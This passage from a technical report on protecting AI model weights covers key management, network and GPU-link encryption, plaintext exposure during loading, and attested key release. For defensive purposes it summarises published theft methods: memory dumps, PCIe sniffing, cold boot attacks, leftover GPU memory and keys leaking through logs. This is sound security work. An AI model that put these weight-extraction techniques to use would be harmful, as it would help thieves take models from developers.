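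To find unintended plaintext, an auditor can take 32 bytes from the middle of an unencrypted shard and search the caches and disks for them. The chance of 32 suitably varied bytes appearing by accident is negligible, so a match means a readable copy exists. Compressed or rounded copies contain different bytes, so they need separate searches. The sequence reveals only 16 of a trillion parameters to the auditor, which is harmless.

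### Starting 200 replicas at once

Loading is most demanding when a developer starts a whole fleet, for example to release a new version. Suppose the example model runs as 200 replicas on two nodes each. Each of the 400 nodes loads 1 TB, half of the model. Over a 50 GB per second network connection, this takes 1,000 / 50 = 20 seconds.

One core that decrypts 5 GB per second would need 200 seconds for the same terabyte, so the node has to spread the work over at least ten cores. Published speeds suggest that 5 GB per second per core is roughly right for AES.

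| Basis | Speed | Needed to keep up with 50 GB/s |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption in this example | 5 GB/s per core | 10 cores |
| CryptoTensors measurement, 256-bit AES | 5.6 GB/s per process | 9 processes |
| LMCache estimate, 128-bit AES | 4 to 8 GB/s per core | 7 to 13 cores |
| CoreWeave measurement, XSalsa20 | 1.3 GB/s per core | 39 cores |

AES with a 256-bit key takes 14 rounds per block instead of 10, so the LMCache estimate would become about 3 to 6 GB per second per core, and decryption would need up to 18 cores. This assumes that doubling the cores doubles the speed, which stops being true once they compete for memory. The loader should decrypt each chunk as it arrives, because if it waits for the whole file, the ten cores start only after 20 seconds and the load takes 40 seconds.

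The network figure is probably more optimistic than the decryption figure. If all 400 nodes receive 50 GB per second, the sources must send 20 TB per second, far more than most storage systems can deliver. At 1 TB per second, the fleet takes 400 seconds to load and each node receives only 2.5 GB per second, which a single core can decrypt. Decryption therefore determines the start-up time only if regional caches or transfers between nodes deliver the weights very quickly.

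Requests to the KMS can be a more serious bottleneck. If the model has 1,000 DEKs and every node unwraps all of them, the fleet makes 400,000 calls. A node that holds half of every matrix needs all 1,000 keys. If each node holds half of the layers instead, it needs only 500 and the total drops to 200,000 calls.

Cloud providers limit how many requests per second a customer can make. Default quotas have ranged from around a thousand to tens of thousands, depending on the provider, region and type of key, and customers can usually ask for more.

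| Keys to unwrap | Calls | Time at 1,000 per second | Time at 10,000 per second | Time at 50,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 per node | 400,000 | 400 s | 40 s | 8 s |
| 500 per node | 200,000 | 200 s | 20 s | 4 s |
| One per node | 400 | 0.4 s | 0.04 s | 0.008 s |

To unwrap 400,000 keys within the 20-second load, the developer needs a quota of 20,000 unwraps per second, which leaves nothing for other work. The quota often covers the whole account, so a fleet start could also block training jobs from saving checkpoints. If the nodes whose requests fail all retry at the same moment, they cause another overload. Each node should therefore wait for a random time that grows with every failed attempt.

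A single model-level key avoids the problem, because each node makes one call and computes the 1,000 shard keys from the result. However, any node can then leak a key to the full 2 TB. This matters less for serving than for training, since a serving node already has half the model in plaintext. The developer can reduce the exposure by writing a separate set of files for each of a replica's two nodes and encrypting each set under its own key. The fleet still makes only 400 calls, and a key leaked from one node decrypts only the half of the model that the node already holds.

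### The danger of cached data keys

Some developers keep 1,000 DEKs per model and cache the unwrapped keys to reduce KMS calls. A small service at each site unwraps all 1,000 keys once and provides them to every node that requests them. This reduces 400,000 KMS calls to 1,000 per site, and the cache takes up only 32 kB.

But the service now makes the access decisions that the KMS used to make. If it gives keys to any machine on the local network, the KMS's policy does not protect the keys at that site. The KMS log will show 1,000 unwrap requests whether one node or 200 replicas loaded the model, so the service has to keep its own log. If the developer revokes a node's rights in the KMS, the node can keep getting keys until the cache expires.

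A key cache on the node is even riskier, because the encrypted weights are often on the same machine. Cached keys should stay in the memory of one process, never on disk, and expire after a fixed time. Ten minutes would be more than enough time for a fleet to start. Jobs that save checkpoints shouldn't reuse cached keys, because nonces might repeat.

A short expiry time makes the fleet more dependent on the KMS. If the KMS fails for an hour, running replicas continue, but any that crash stay down because they can't decrypt their local files. The developer can keep keys longer and accept longer exposure, or pay for a second KMS region and spare replicas. For a model whose theft would be irreversible, the spare capacity is the better choice, since an hour of reduced service does no lasting damage.

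## Encrypting weights in transit between machines and sites

A shard that the application encrypted before upload stays encrypted as it crosses a network, but many other transfers carry plaintext. During training, GPUs constantly exchange data that hasn't been written to a file and that bypasses the software that normally encrypts network traffic. The right protection depends on which of four routes the data takes.

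| Journey | What travels | Usual protection | Where encryption begins and ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage to node | Shards and keys | TLS 1.3 | From the storage service to the loading program |
| Node to node | Gradients, updated weights | Often none; IPsec, PSP or Ultra Ethernet's security layer | From one network card to the other |
| Accelerator to accelerator | Gradients, partial results | NVLink encryption on recent GPUs | From one GPU to the other |
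| Site to site | Anything that leaves the building | IPsec, MACsec or both | From one site's encryptor to the other's |

TLS 1.3 is the protocol that secures websites. Two programs agree on a symmetric key, the server proves its identity with a certificate, and the sender's processor encrypts the data before it leaves the machine. The standard only requires software to support 128-bit AES, so a developer following the EU Code's 256-bit rule has to restrict connections to 256-bit keys.

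A TLS connection ends at whichever machine has the certificate's private key. In large services, this is often a load balancer, which distributes requests among servers. It decrypts the traffic and may forward it in plaintext. This does little harm to an encrypted shard, but replies from a KMS contain unwrapped DEKs. A load balancer that decrypts those replies has the 32 kB of keys needed to decrypt a whole checkpoint. The connection should therefore end inside the KMS, unless the KMS encrypts the DEKs separately for the receiving TEE.

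IPsec encrypts whole internet packets without involving the programs that send them. It can run between two machines or between two gateways. If it runs between gateways, the traffic is in plaintext on each site's internal network. MACsec protects a single connection between two ports, which Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* calls "hop to hop". Each switch that uses it decrypts a packet and encrypts it again for the next cable. If a transfer passes through three switches, MACsec prevents someone who taps any of the four cables from reading the data, but an intruder on any of the switches can read all of it.

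Google designed PSP so that network cards could encrypt huge numbers of connections. The receiving card derives each connection's key from a secret device key and a number in the packet, so it doesn't have to store every key. The programs at each end usually exchange the connection keys over TLS first. According to KernelNewbies' *Linux 6.18*, that release added PSP for TCP. NVIDIA's *Networking Linux Kernel Upstream Release Notes* list PSP support for ConnectX-7 and later cards.

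### Why RDMA bypasses TLS

In an ordinary transfer, the sending program passes its data to the operating system, which cuts it into packets, and the receiving machine's processor reassembles them. This is too slow for large training clusters. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) transfers data without using either machine's processor to move it. The receiving program registers a region of memory with its network card and gives the sender the region's address and an access key. The sending card then reads the data from its own machine's memory, and the receiving card writes it into the registered region.

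*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi et al., 2026) compared RDMA and TCP on network cards rated at 40 gigabits per second. RDMA reached 37.2 gigabits per second with a delay of 0.74 microseconds, while TCP reached 21.6 gigabits per second with a delay of 8.95 microseconds.

TLS relies on the processor to encrypt data before sending it and decrypt it on arrival, but RDMA transfers data without involving the processor in this way. Training clusters often let the network card read GPU memory directly, so the weights never enter the main memory, where a processor could encrypt them. Bångsbo and colleagues point out that RDMA also has no encryption of its own. Its access key doesn't protect the data from an eavesdropper, because the key travels in the packets in plaintext.

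RDMA runs over InfiniBand, a dedicated network technology, or over Ethernet. The usual Ethernet version, RoCE v2, puts the data into ordinary internet packets. *The Life of a Token* (2026) notes that engineers can inspect these packets with standard tools, which an intruder with access to the network can also use. But the ordinary format allows IPsec to encrypt the packets.

### What encrypting network cards offer

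A network card can encrypt each packet on its way out and decrypt it on arrival without involving the processor. *RoCE BALBOA* (2025) reports a test of this on a reprogrammable 100-gigabit card. The AES circuit added 25 nanoseconds of latency, and the card still ran at the link's full speed of 12.5 GB per second. Sixteen processor cores doing the same work reached about 3.6 GB per second, less than a third of that speed.

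The comparison makes software look worse than it is. Part of the gap came from how the processor detected incoming data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) puts the limit of a single core on a newer processor at 13.9 GB per second for 256-bit AES-GCM, enough for the whole 100-gigabit link. The card also had an easier job because it used ECB, the simplest AES mode, which turns identical blocks into identical ciphertext and doesn't detect tampering.

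Commercial products may not perform as well as the prototype. *RoCE BALBOA* cites preliminary tests and earlier research in which the encryption hardware on NVIDIA's BlueField cards couldn't keep up with the network connection. A developer should therefore measure a card's throughput with encryption switched on before buying thousands.

Encrypting in a switch instead works much less well. Bångsbo and colleagues programmed a switch without encryption hardware to run AES, and each 16-byte block had to pass through it ten times. Throughput peaked at 1.9 gigabits per second, again in ECB mode. The cable from the sending machine to the switch still carried plaintext.

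For RoCE v2, IPsec in the network card is the main option today, since Linux's PSP support covers only TCP. It is hard to scale because each pair of cards needs two keys, one for each direction. If 1,000 cards all communicate with one another, each card needs 1,998 keys, and with 100,000 cards, each needs about 200,000. According to Semiconductor Engineering's article, MACsec and IPsec can reach terabits per second but lack the features and scalability that such networks need.

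Ultra Ethernet, a standard for AI networks whose first full version came out in June 2025, has a security layer for encrypting traffic between machines. heise's *This is what the new standard for Ethernet in AI clusters* describes a design based on IPsec and PSP, with AES-GCM, protection against replayed packets, and group keys. SemiAnalysis' *The New AI Networks* explains that the standard assigns network endpoints to jobs, which can include encrypted domains. The network cards in one training run could then share a group key instead of storing a key for every pair. But a leaked group key can expose the whole group's traffic, so each run should have its own key.

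Rambus, which sells circuit designs for this encryption layer, says only the network cards need to handle it. Switches forward the packets without decrypting them, so an intruder on a switch sees ciphertext. Rambus offers an encryption engine designed for up to 1.6 terabits per second, but that speed was not measured in a training cluster. Cards that support both Ultra Ethernet and RoCE still need IPsec for the RoCE traffic.

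### Which GPUs encrypt their links

Within a server, GPUs exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection, which is much faster than the network. Whether they encrypt this data depends on the hardware generation and on whether the operator has turned on confidential computing, the mode that makes the GPU part of a TEE.

| Generation | NVLink traffic in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | In plaintext when several GPUs work together |
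| Blackwell (HGX B200, B300) | Encrypted among up to eight GPUs |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Protection extends to a whole rack, according to NVIDIA |

The Hopper entry follows *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose this traffic, but adds that equipment for reading NVLink may be hard to obtain. That difficulty offers some protection against a thief but very little against a state. The Rubin entry is based on NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions*.

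In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user found that NVLink didn't work in confidential mode on an eight-GPU machine, and a reply said support would come in a later software release. A user later confirmed that B200 systems worked with driver version 590. An auditor should therefore check the driver version and the mode as well as the GPU model.

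Other manufacturers' chips need separate checks. UALink, a rival connection for accelerators, has its own security framework, UALinkSec, which Neustadter and van der Leest describe in *Securing UALink*. A developer who trains on one manufacturer's chips and serves on another's has to verify both.

Asad and Grunseid, who work for a company in the confidential computing business, measured the slowdown from confidential mode by running each workload with it on and off on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Confidential mode reduced the bandwidth for copying data between GPUs by 11 to 12 percent when dedicated copying hardware did the work and by 18 percent when the GPUs' compute cores did it. Small writes took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. For operations in which the GPUs add up or redistribute their results, the paper reports a 10 percent loss, but its bandwidth figures work out to losses of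 16 percent for adding and 13 percent for redistributing.

Complete workloads lose less if they spend most of their time computing.

| Workload on B200 GPUs | GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format | 8 | 13% more time |
| Training the same model in 8-bit format | 8 | 24% more time |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 8 | 11% more time |
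| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model, long answers | 8 | About 3% fewer tokens |
| Serving the same model, long answers | 4 | 1.5% fewer tokens |
| Serving the same model, short answers | 8 | 14% fewer tokens |

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, which can be on different GPUs. Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire training slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs. A slowdown of 11 to 13 percent would add 10 to 12 days to a 90-day run, if the result from one server holds for a cluster. A developer can reduce the slowdown in serving by dividing the model so that GPUs exchange less data. Using four GPUs instead of eight halved the slowdown and kept 94 percent of the output.

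### Encrypting the file once at its source

When the developer sends the 2 TB serving files to another site, the files might pass through a load balancer, a gateway at each site and a regional cache before reaching a node. If only the connections are encrypted, each of the four relays can decrypt the weights, and one badly configured connection exposes them. The release job can avoid this by encrypting the files before they are sent, so that the relays handle only ciphertext.

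Encrypting the connection is still worthwhile. TLS hides file names and the credentials that a node uses to request a shard, and it lets the node verify that it has reached the right server. TLS adds a second round of AES, which would take roughly another ten processor cores on a node receiving 50 GB per second unless the network card handles the connection's encryption.

### Gradients and freshly updated weights

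Encrypting at the source works for finished files, but gradients, the adjustments that each group of GPUs calculates from its share of the training data, still have to be added together after they leave the GPU. In a common method, the GPUs form a ring, and each one receives a partial sum from its neighbour, adds its own numbers and passes on the result. With ordinary encryption, a GPU can't add to a number it can't read, so every GPU has to decrypt what it receives, and the result has to be encrypted again for the next connection.

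One full set of gradients for the example model takes up 2 TB in 16-bit format. Training systems that shard the optimizer state also send the updated weights around the cluster after each step, so someone who taps all of those links can copy the current model without accessing a checkpoint.

The weight broadcast in reinforcement learning is less clear-cut. After each update, the training machines send the 2 TB of new weights to every replica. They could encrypt the weights once under a new DEK and let replicas pass on the ciphertext, but speed is a problem.

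Suppose a replica runs on two nodes with eight GPUs each, and every GPU has its own 400-gigabit network card, which delivers 50 GB per second. The 16 cards can receive 2,000 GB in

2,000 / (16 × 50) = 2.5 seconds.

Each node has to decrypt 400 GB per second to keep up. At 5 GB per second per core, that takes 80 cores, and even at Asad and Grunseid's 13.9 GB per second, it takes 29. The data also has to pass through main memory, which RDMA was supposed to avoid, and this leaves another plaintext copy there.

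Network cards that encrypt traffic are better suited to this broadcast. If the cards keep up with the link, the transfer still takes 2.5 seconds. If they lose 18 percent of their bandwidth, it takes about 3 seconds. The cards encrypt the weights again for every replica, but this uses no processor cores. The weights stay in plaintext on the short path between each GPU and its card, and in any main-memory buffers at either end.

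Encrypted NVLink and fast RDMA don't yet work together on the B200 system that Asad and Grunseid describe. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks the network card from accessing its memory, so the data has to go through the CPU at about 10 GB per second per GPU. Each GPU in the example receives 125 GB, so the broadcast would take at least 12.5 seconds instead of 2.5. Over a thousand updates, that adds 2.8 hours. These times are estimates because Asad and Grunseid didn't measure transfers between servers. They expect a newer hardware standard, TDISP, to make direct transfers possible in confidential mode once both the GPU and the network card support it.

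Until then, a developer has to choose between a slow network with encrypted GPU links and a fast network with plaintext on NVLink. For a cluster in the developer's own guarded building, the fast network with encrypting cards is more practical, because reading NVLink traffic requires physical access to the servers. In a rented data centre, the operator has that access, so confidential mode may be worth the slower network.

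The choice is easier for replicas at a distant site, where the developer should encrypt the update once at its source, as with any other file. The 2 TB takes 160 seconds to send over a 100-gigabit line, and three cores can encrypt it that fast.

### The SL5 Standard's rules for links

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires hardware encryption on all connections between accelerators that handle protected weights, which stops someone who taps a cable. It also requires end-to-end encryption, which keeps data encrypted until it is inside the accelerator and so stops an intruder who controls the server. The accelerator must block the server's access to accelerator memory before decrypting anything, and must finish encrypting before allowing access again. Blackwell doesn't fully meet this requirement, because its memory isolation depends on a TEE in the server's processor.

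The draft calls for at least two inline encryptors in series between sites. These dedicated devices encrypt all traffic passing through them. They must come from different suppliers, and each needs a cryptographic module validated to FIPS 140-3 Level 3. The approach comes from the NSA, whose *Multi-Site Connectivity Capability Package V1.1* (2018) describes how to protect classified data on untrusted networks with multiple encrypted tunnels, using IPsec, MACsec or both.

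An attacker who breaks into the outer encryptor from the network finds only the ciphertext from the inner one. As with two layers of disk encryption, this protects the data only if the two devices don't share a flaw. Two devices in series also give the link two points of failure. The draft leaves open how to provide spares for encryptors that cut the connection when they fail.

The two encryptors connect offices and data centres in the wider secure network. They aren't meant for moving whole models, whose weights stay in enclaves, each within a single facility. The draft prohibits direct network connections between enclaves and requires hardware that limits how much data can leave each one, but it doesn't give a figure for the limit.

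Such a limit could be tight for the example model. With its weights rounded to 4 bits, a copy is 500 GB. If removing that copy has to take at least a year, the enclave can send out about 16 kB per second, or about 4,000 tokens per second at roughly 4 bytes per token. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, one eight-GPU server running a smaller model produced about 2,500 to 6,000 tokens per second under moderate to heavy load, so the limit would cover the text from roughly one server. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning from its responses and summarising results before they leave the enclave.

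Any transfer above the limit has to go on encrypted physical media. The release job can encrypt the 2 TB of serving files before writing them to a drive. The DEKs should travel separately, and the receiving site should check the signature and version number before loading anything. One 2 TB delivery a day averages 23 MB per second, which is enough for new releases but far too slow for an update after every training step. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning could run at several sites that exchange gradients by drive once a day.

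They also doubt whether anyone can secure long-distance connections against states, even with several validated encryptors in series, and list this among the draft's open questions. According to the draft, one supplier's device could fail through its firmware, hardware design, key management or handling of network protocols. These are likelier weak points than AES itself. An attacker can also record the traffic and try to break the key exchange later with a quantum computer. If long links can't be secured, Thiergart and colleagues expect the physical-media rule to severely restrict or prevent training across distant sites.

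## Where weights are unencrypted during loading and computation

A serving node has to decrypt the model weights before it can answer any requests, however the encrypted weights reach it. On a server without a trusted execution environment (TEE), the decrypted weights then stay in memory that the operating system can read.

### One load, step by step

Each of the 400 nodes that serve the example model holds half of the weights, 1 TB, spread over eight GPUs with 125 GB each. A load goes as follows:

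1. The ciphertext arrives from the network or the local drive and lands in main memory. It is useless to an intruder, but the node also holds the credential that it uses to request keys from the KMS.
2. The loading program sends the wrapped DEKs to the KMS and receives them in plaintext over TLS. The TLS software decrypts the reply into a buffer, the loader copies each key out of it, and the AES code expands the 32 bytes into 240 bytes of round keys. One process can therefore hold three copies of a key. The expanded copy is the easiest to find, because the round keys follow from one another by a fixed rule and a program can scan memory for bytes that fit it.
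3. The loader decrypts the chunks in main memory. When Zhu and colleagues loaded a tensor of about 300 MiB, memory use peaked at nearly 900 MiB, because the program held the ciphertext, the plaintext and a further plaintext copy for Python at the same time.
4. The GPUs fetch the weights over PCIe, the bus that connects them to the rest of the server. At 63 GB per second, 125 GB takes about two seconds. An ordinary server doesn't encrypt this traffic.
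5. The weights stay in GPU memory for as long as the replica runs, often for weeks. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, point out that PyTorch and vLLM put them in large, continuous blocks in a predictable order, so the raw bytes are enough to work out the layers and their shapes.

| Step | What is readable | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Ciphertext arrives | The KMS credential | Root user, hypervisor operator |
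| KMS returns the DEKs | The credential and the DEKs | The same, a debugger under the loader's account, a person who can get at the memory chips |
| Loader decrypts | Up to 1 TB of weights, and the keys | All of these, and any device on the bus with unrestricted access to main memory |
| GPUs fetch the weights | Weights in motion, for a few seconds | Root user, hypervisor operator, a probe on the bus |
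| Replica runs | 125 GB per GPU, for weeks | Root user through the GPU driver, hypervisor operator, other programs or GPUs if the isolation between them fails |

A root user has full control of the operating system. A hypervisor divides one physical server into several virtual machines, and its operator can copy a virtual machine's memory from outside without leaving a trace inside. A debugger doesn't necessarily need root rights, because on many Linux systems a program can attach to another one running under the same account and read all of its memory.

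### What researchers have recovered from memory

The most reliable way to recover unencrypted weights is to copy the memory of a running machine. In *AI Psychiatry*, Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024) recovered 30 models from images of main and GPU memory with 100 percent accuracy and ran them in another process. The models came from small research datasets, but the main difference with a larger model is that copying takes longer. *Achieving Zen*, the follow-up by Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues (2026), recovers the code of deployed models as well as their weights.

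*Hermes Attack* (2020) describes how to reconstruct models from PCIe traffic with no loss of accuracy. The weights are exposed only briefly, as they cross the bus, so the probe must be in place at that time. However, an attacker who can crash the replica can force a reload.

An attacker has much more time to copy weights from GPU memory. Jain and colleagues cite an attack in which an altered driver copies out the memory's contents whenever the bus is idle, without interrupting the model. According to *GPUBreach* (2026), another user of the same GPU can read a model's weights from the GPU's memory. The researchers used the stolen weights only to identify the model's family and left recovering a working copy to later research.

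Memory chips keep their contents for a short time after losing power, and for longer if cooled, so someone with physical access can also read the weights after cutting the power. *DeepFreeze* (2021) used this method, called a cold boot attack, to recover the model from a commercial edge device (a small machine that runs AI outside a data centre), although some of the weights contained errors.

Reading weights from electromagnetic emissions is too slow a way to steal a large model. The attack in *BarraCUDA* (2023) took six minutes per 16-bit weight, so a trillion weights would take about 11 million years. That slowness would not protect an encryption key, because the attacker needs only 32 bytes.

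### Copies that nobody meant to make

**Swap.** Swapping can write decrypted weights from main memory to disk, unless the loader has locked that memory for transfers to the GPU. Hermes Codex, an unsigned guide to digital forensics, describes how this can happen to the intermediate results of users' conversations after inference software has moved them out of a full GPU.

**Crash dumps.** If the loader crashes, Linux may save the program's entire memory, including hundreds of gigabytes of weights and every DEK, to a file. Engineers tend to copy this file to a less protected machine to find the bug. Microsoft at first thought the signing key stolen by Storm-0558 had left its isolated environment this way. It later said it had not found a dump containing the key, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

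**Page cache.** Even with application encryption, any program that reads or writes a decrypted file fills the operating system's cache with readable weights.

**Copies left by format conversion.** A simple release script writes the converted weights to a temporary directory, and a second program encrypts them. If the second program fails, up to 2 TB of plaintext weights stays in that directory. Conversion can also leave copies in memory. *DeepSteal* (2021) reports that when PyTorch runs a model on a CPU, it makes a rearranged copy of each layer's weights and uses that copy for every request. A loader that wipes only the original weights would leave the rearranged copy in memory.

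**Uncleared GPU memory** *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management* (2016) describes recovering images that earlier programs had left in GPU memory. *LeftoverLocals* (2024), a disclosure by the security company Trail of Bits, concerns local memory, the small, fast memory that a GPU uses for intermediate results. The affected GPUs didn't clear this memory between programs, so an attacker's program could read what the previous one had left.

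The LeftoverLocals vulnerability lets one program read data that another program has left in a GPU's local memory. On one AMD card, it leaked about 5.5 MB each time the victim's program used the GPU. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this added up to 181 MB per question, enough to reconstruct the answer. Trail of Bits showed that an attacker could steal answers rather than weights, but weights can pass through the same memory.

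The flaw affected GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. The CERT Coordination Center reported that the tests had not found it on NVIDIA devices. Apple fixed it in its A17 and M3 chips. AMD planned a mode that clears local memory between programs, but ITPro reported that it would be off by default.

**Keys in logs and environment variables.** Environment variables are settings that a program normally passes to every program it starts, and error reports often include them. In 2021, attackers altered a script from Codecov, a maker of software-testing tools, so that it sent customers' environment variables to the attackers' server. Logs can also expose secrets. In 2018, Twitter found that it had been writing users' passwords to an internal log before hashing them. A DEK in a log is especially dangerous because companies copy logs to central systems, keep them for a long time and let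 many employees search them.

### Countermeasures in order

The developer should deal with the copies on disk first. They survive a restart, and changing a few settings prevents most of them.

| Order | Measure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turn off swap, hibernation and crash dumps; keep temporary directories in memory | Load a test model, make the loader crash, then search the disks for a known piece of its weights |
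| 2 | Keep keys and credentials out of logs, command lines and environment variables | Use a test DEK with a known value and search for it in all of these, including in text encodings |
| 3 | Overwrite the DEKs and the plaintext in main memory after the GPUs have the weights | Copy main memory an hour later and search it for the keys and weights |
| 4 | Block debuggers, memory-copying tools and unsigned additions to the operating system; remove routine root access | Try to attach a debugger and copy memory, first from an engineer's account, then as root |
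| 5 | Reserve each GPU for one customer, clear its memory between jobs and limit which memory each device can reach | Fill GPU memory with a pattern in one job and look for it from the next |
| 6 | Scatter the weights in GPU memory | Copy GPU memory and try to rebuild the model |

For the first measure, the release job should convert one file at a time in memory and encrypt it before writing anything. Without crash dumps, engineers have to reproduce crashes with a low-value test model. This is inconvenient but safer than sending 1 TB of weights to a debugging server.

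A developer who keeps a plaintext cache in main memory for fast restarts can't wipe all of that memory, but can still wipe the DEKs and the loader's spare copies. The KMS credential usually has to stay, because the node needs it to load the model again. It is often the most valuable secret on the node. An intruder who can already read the GPUs gains little from the DEKs for the same weights, but could use a poorly restricted credential to decrypt other models too.

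The fourth measure comes after the third because it blocks the tools needed to test the third. *Memory Forensics on ML Processes*, by ddermendzhiev, explains how to inspect a running PyTorch program with a debugger, copy the machine's memory, and use free software to search the copy for models. An auditor can run these tools on an unprotected test server first. If the tools don't find the model there, finding nothing on the protected server proves very little.

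Blocking these tools doesn't permanently stop a root user, who can restart the machine with different settings or replace the loader. A separate system should therefore raise an alarm at every unplanned restart. None of these settings stops a hypervisor operator, who works underneath the operating system, and this is the main reason to use a TEE.

The fifth measure uses an IOMMU, a component that limits which parts of main memory a device can access. Nearly every server processor has one, but administrators often turn it off or loosen its restrictions for speed, so an auditor should check the running configuration as well as the hardware's specification.

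Scattering the weights comes last because it only makes theft more laborious. Jain and colleagues' system limits bus traffic, shuffles the weights within and between layers, and spreads them over physical memory, with almost no loss of speed in their tests. The weights remain in plaintext. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder rather than to keep the weights secret, and that someone who controls the operating system or hypervisor can defeat any such method.

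### Why computing on encrypted data doesn't solve the problem

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A language model also needs functions such as exponentials, which programmers approximate with polynomials. Each multiplication uses up part of a ciphertext's capacity for further computation, and a slow step called bootstrapping restores it.

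Most of this research protects the user's prompt, not the model. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the server holds the weights in plaintext, and its security analysis treats them as public. An intruder could copy the model from that server as easily as from any other server.

Computing on encrypted data is also extremely slow. The latest measurement is from *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which ran Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Processing a prompt of 128 encrypted tokens took 94.5 seconds on one H100 GPU and 25.3 seconds on eight. One H100 can read the model's 16 GB of weights in about 5 milliseconds, and ordinary processing of such a short prompt takes little longer, so the encrypted version is roughly 20,000 times slower on one GPU. *LLM-Redactor*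 (2026) gives a range of 10,000 to 100,000 times slower, but did not measure it.

Those 94.5 seconds don't include generating an answer. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) kept the whole process on the server, and GPT-2 small, a model with about 124 million parameters, took 544 seconds per token on an H100.

A developer could encrypt the weights as well, but multiplying two encrypted numbers takes more computation than multiplying an encrypted number by a plain one. Encrypted weights also take up more space. In the standard benchmark settings that You and colleagues use, a full-capacity ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers in about 25 MB, or 750 bytes per number instead of 2. The example model could therefore grow from 2 TB to as much as 750 TB.

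When a server computes with encrypted weights, its answers are also encrypted, and in the usual scheme the key that decrypts them also decrypts the weights. Some machine has to use that key for every answer, so the developer has to guard that machine as closely as a server that holds unencrypted weights.

Secure multi-party computation divides each number between several parties. With two servers, a weight w becomes two shares,

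w = w₀ + w₁ (mod 2ⁿ)

where w₀ is random. Neither share reveals anything about w, and the servers follow a protocol that computes the model's answer from the shares. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026), in *FuseFSS*, assume two servers that don't collude. Their system treats the weights as public by default, but can also work with weights split into shares. If the same company runs both servers, an intruder with its administrator's credentials can simply add the shares together.

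In another version, the two parties are the model's provider and its customer. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), the customer learns nothing about the weights. The provider still has them in plaintext, so this method can replace sending the model to customers, but the provider's server still needs protection.

The same survey cites PUMA, a system that needed about five minutes per token for a 7-billion-parameter model divided between three parties. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, the example model would take about 12 hours per token. Communication between the parties causes only part of the delay. In *Federated Inference* (2026), small neural networks ran 50 to 200 times slower even when a single party did all the computing and sent nothing over a network.

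Even a fast version of either method would leave plaintext weights on the machines that train the model and prepare it for release.

### Is encryption at rest still worthwhile?

If the weights are in plaintext on 400 serving nodes all day, encrypting the files gives no protection against an intruder with root access to those nodes. Encryption also achieves little for a small company that stores and serves its model on one server under one administrator, where it mainly protects against the theft of a switched-off drive.

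The example developer has far more places to protect. Without encryption, anyone who runs the checkpoint storage, backups, a regional cache or a relay between sites could take a readable copy of the weights. If the application encrypts them, only the machines that train, evaluate, release and serve the model handle plaintext.

Theft from the remaining machines is also harder. The thief has to break into a running system, copy half of the model from each of two nodes, and move 2 TB past the network monitoring. Someone with an unencrypted backup can read it at home, even years later, but the weights in a node's memory disappear soon after the power goes off.

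But this advantage depends on how many people can control the machines that decrypt the weights. If 500 engineers have root access to the serving nodes, encrypting the files keeps out only the storage staff. An auditor should ask for a list of everyone who can become root on those machines or change the code that runs there. If the list is much longer than RAND's third security level allows, the developer should reduce the number of people with this access before paying for a second layer of disk encryption.

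## Releasing keys only to verified hardware

A TEE can keep root users and hypervisor operators away from the weights, but only if the KMS releases the DEKs to the TEE alone. An ordinary credential can't guarantee this, because an intruder can copy it to another machine. In attested key release, the KMS instead requires proof of what the hardware is and what code it has loaded. Pattern Labs and Anthropic published a reference design for this in June 2025.

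### The exchange, message by message

Suppose a serving node has fetched its half of the example model as ciphertext. The program in the TEE contains no keys yet. Its image is normally unencrypted, so anyone could extract a built-in key. It gets the DEKs as follows:

1. The TEE opens a TLS connection to the KMS, which sends a challenge N, a random number it has never used before.
2. The TEE generates a temporary key pair in its own memory, with public key p and private key s.
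3. The hardware signs an attestation: A = Sign(attestation key, measurements ‖ firmware version ‖ debug setting ‖ p ‖ N). The measurements are hashes of the code it has loaded.
4. The TEE sends A and the wrapped DEKs to the KMS.
5. The KMS checks A. If everything is in order, the HSM computes D = Unwrap(K, W) for each wrapped key W, and the KMS returns E = Encrypt(p, D).
6. The TEE computes D = Decrypt(s, E), decrypts the weights, and overwrites D and s.

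The challenge is an addition to the published design, which doesn't spell out a defence against replayed attestations. Intel's and AMD's attestations have room for only 64 bytes of the TEE's own data, so in practice the TEE inserts a hash of p and N and sends p separately. One attestation can cover all 1,000 wrapped DEKs, so starting the fleet takes 400 attestation checks, although the HSM still has to unwrap every key.

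*Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft NIST report, instead splits the work between two services. A remote attestation service checks the evidence from the hardware, and the relying party decides which keys that machine may have. The prototype runs an encrypted model on sample health data. Whoever controls the attestation service can vouch for any machine, so it needs as much protection as the KMS.

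### The attack that each check stops

| Check or step | Attack it stops |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer has certified the attestation key | An ordinary computer poses as a TEE |
| The measurements are on the approved list | An intruder loads an altered program that copies out the weights |
| Debugging is off | An intruder runs the approved program and reads its memory with a debugger |
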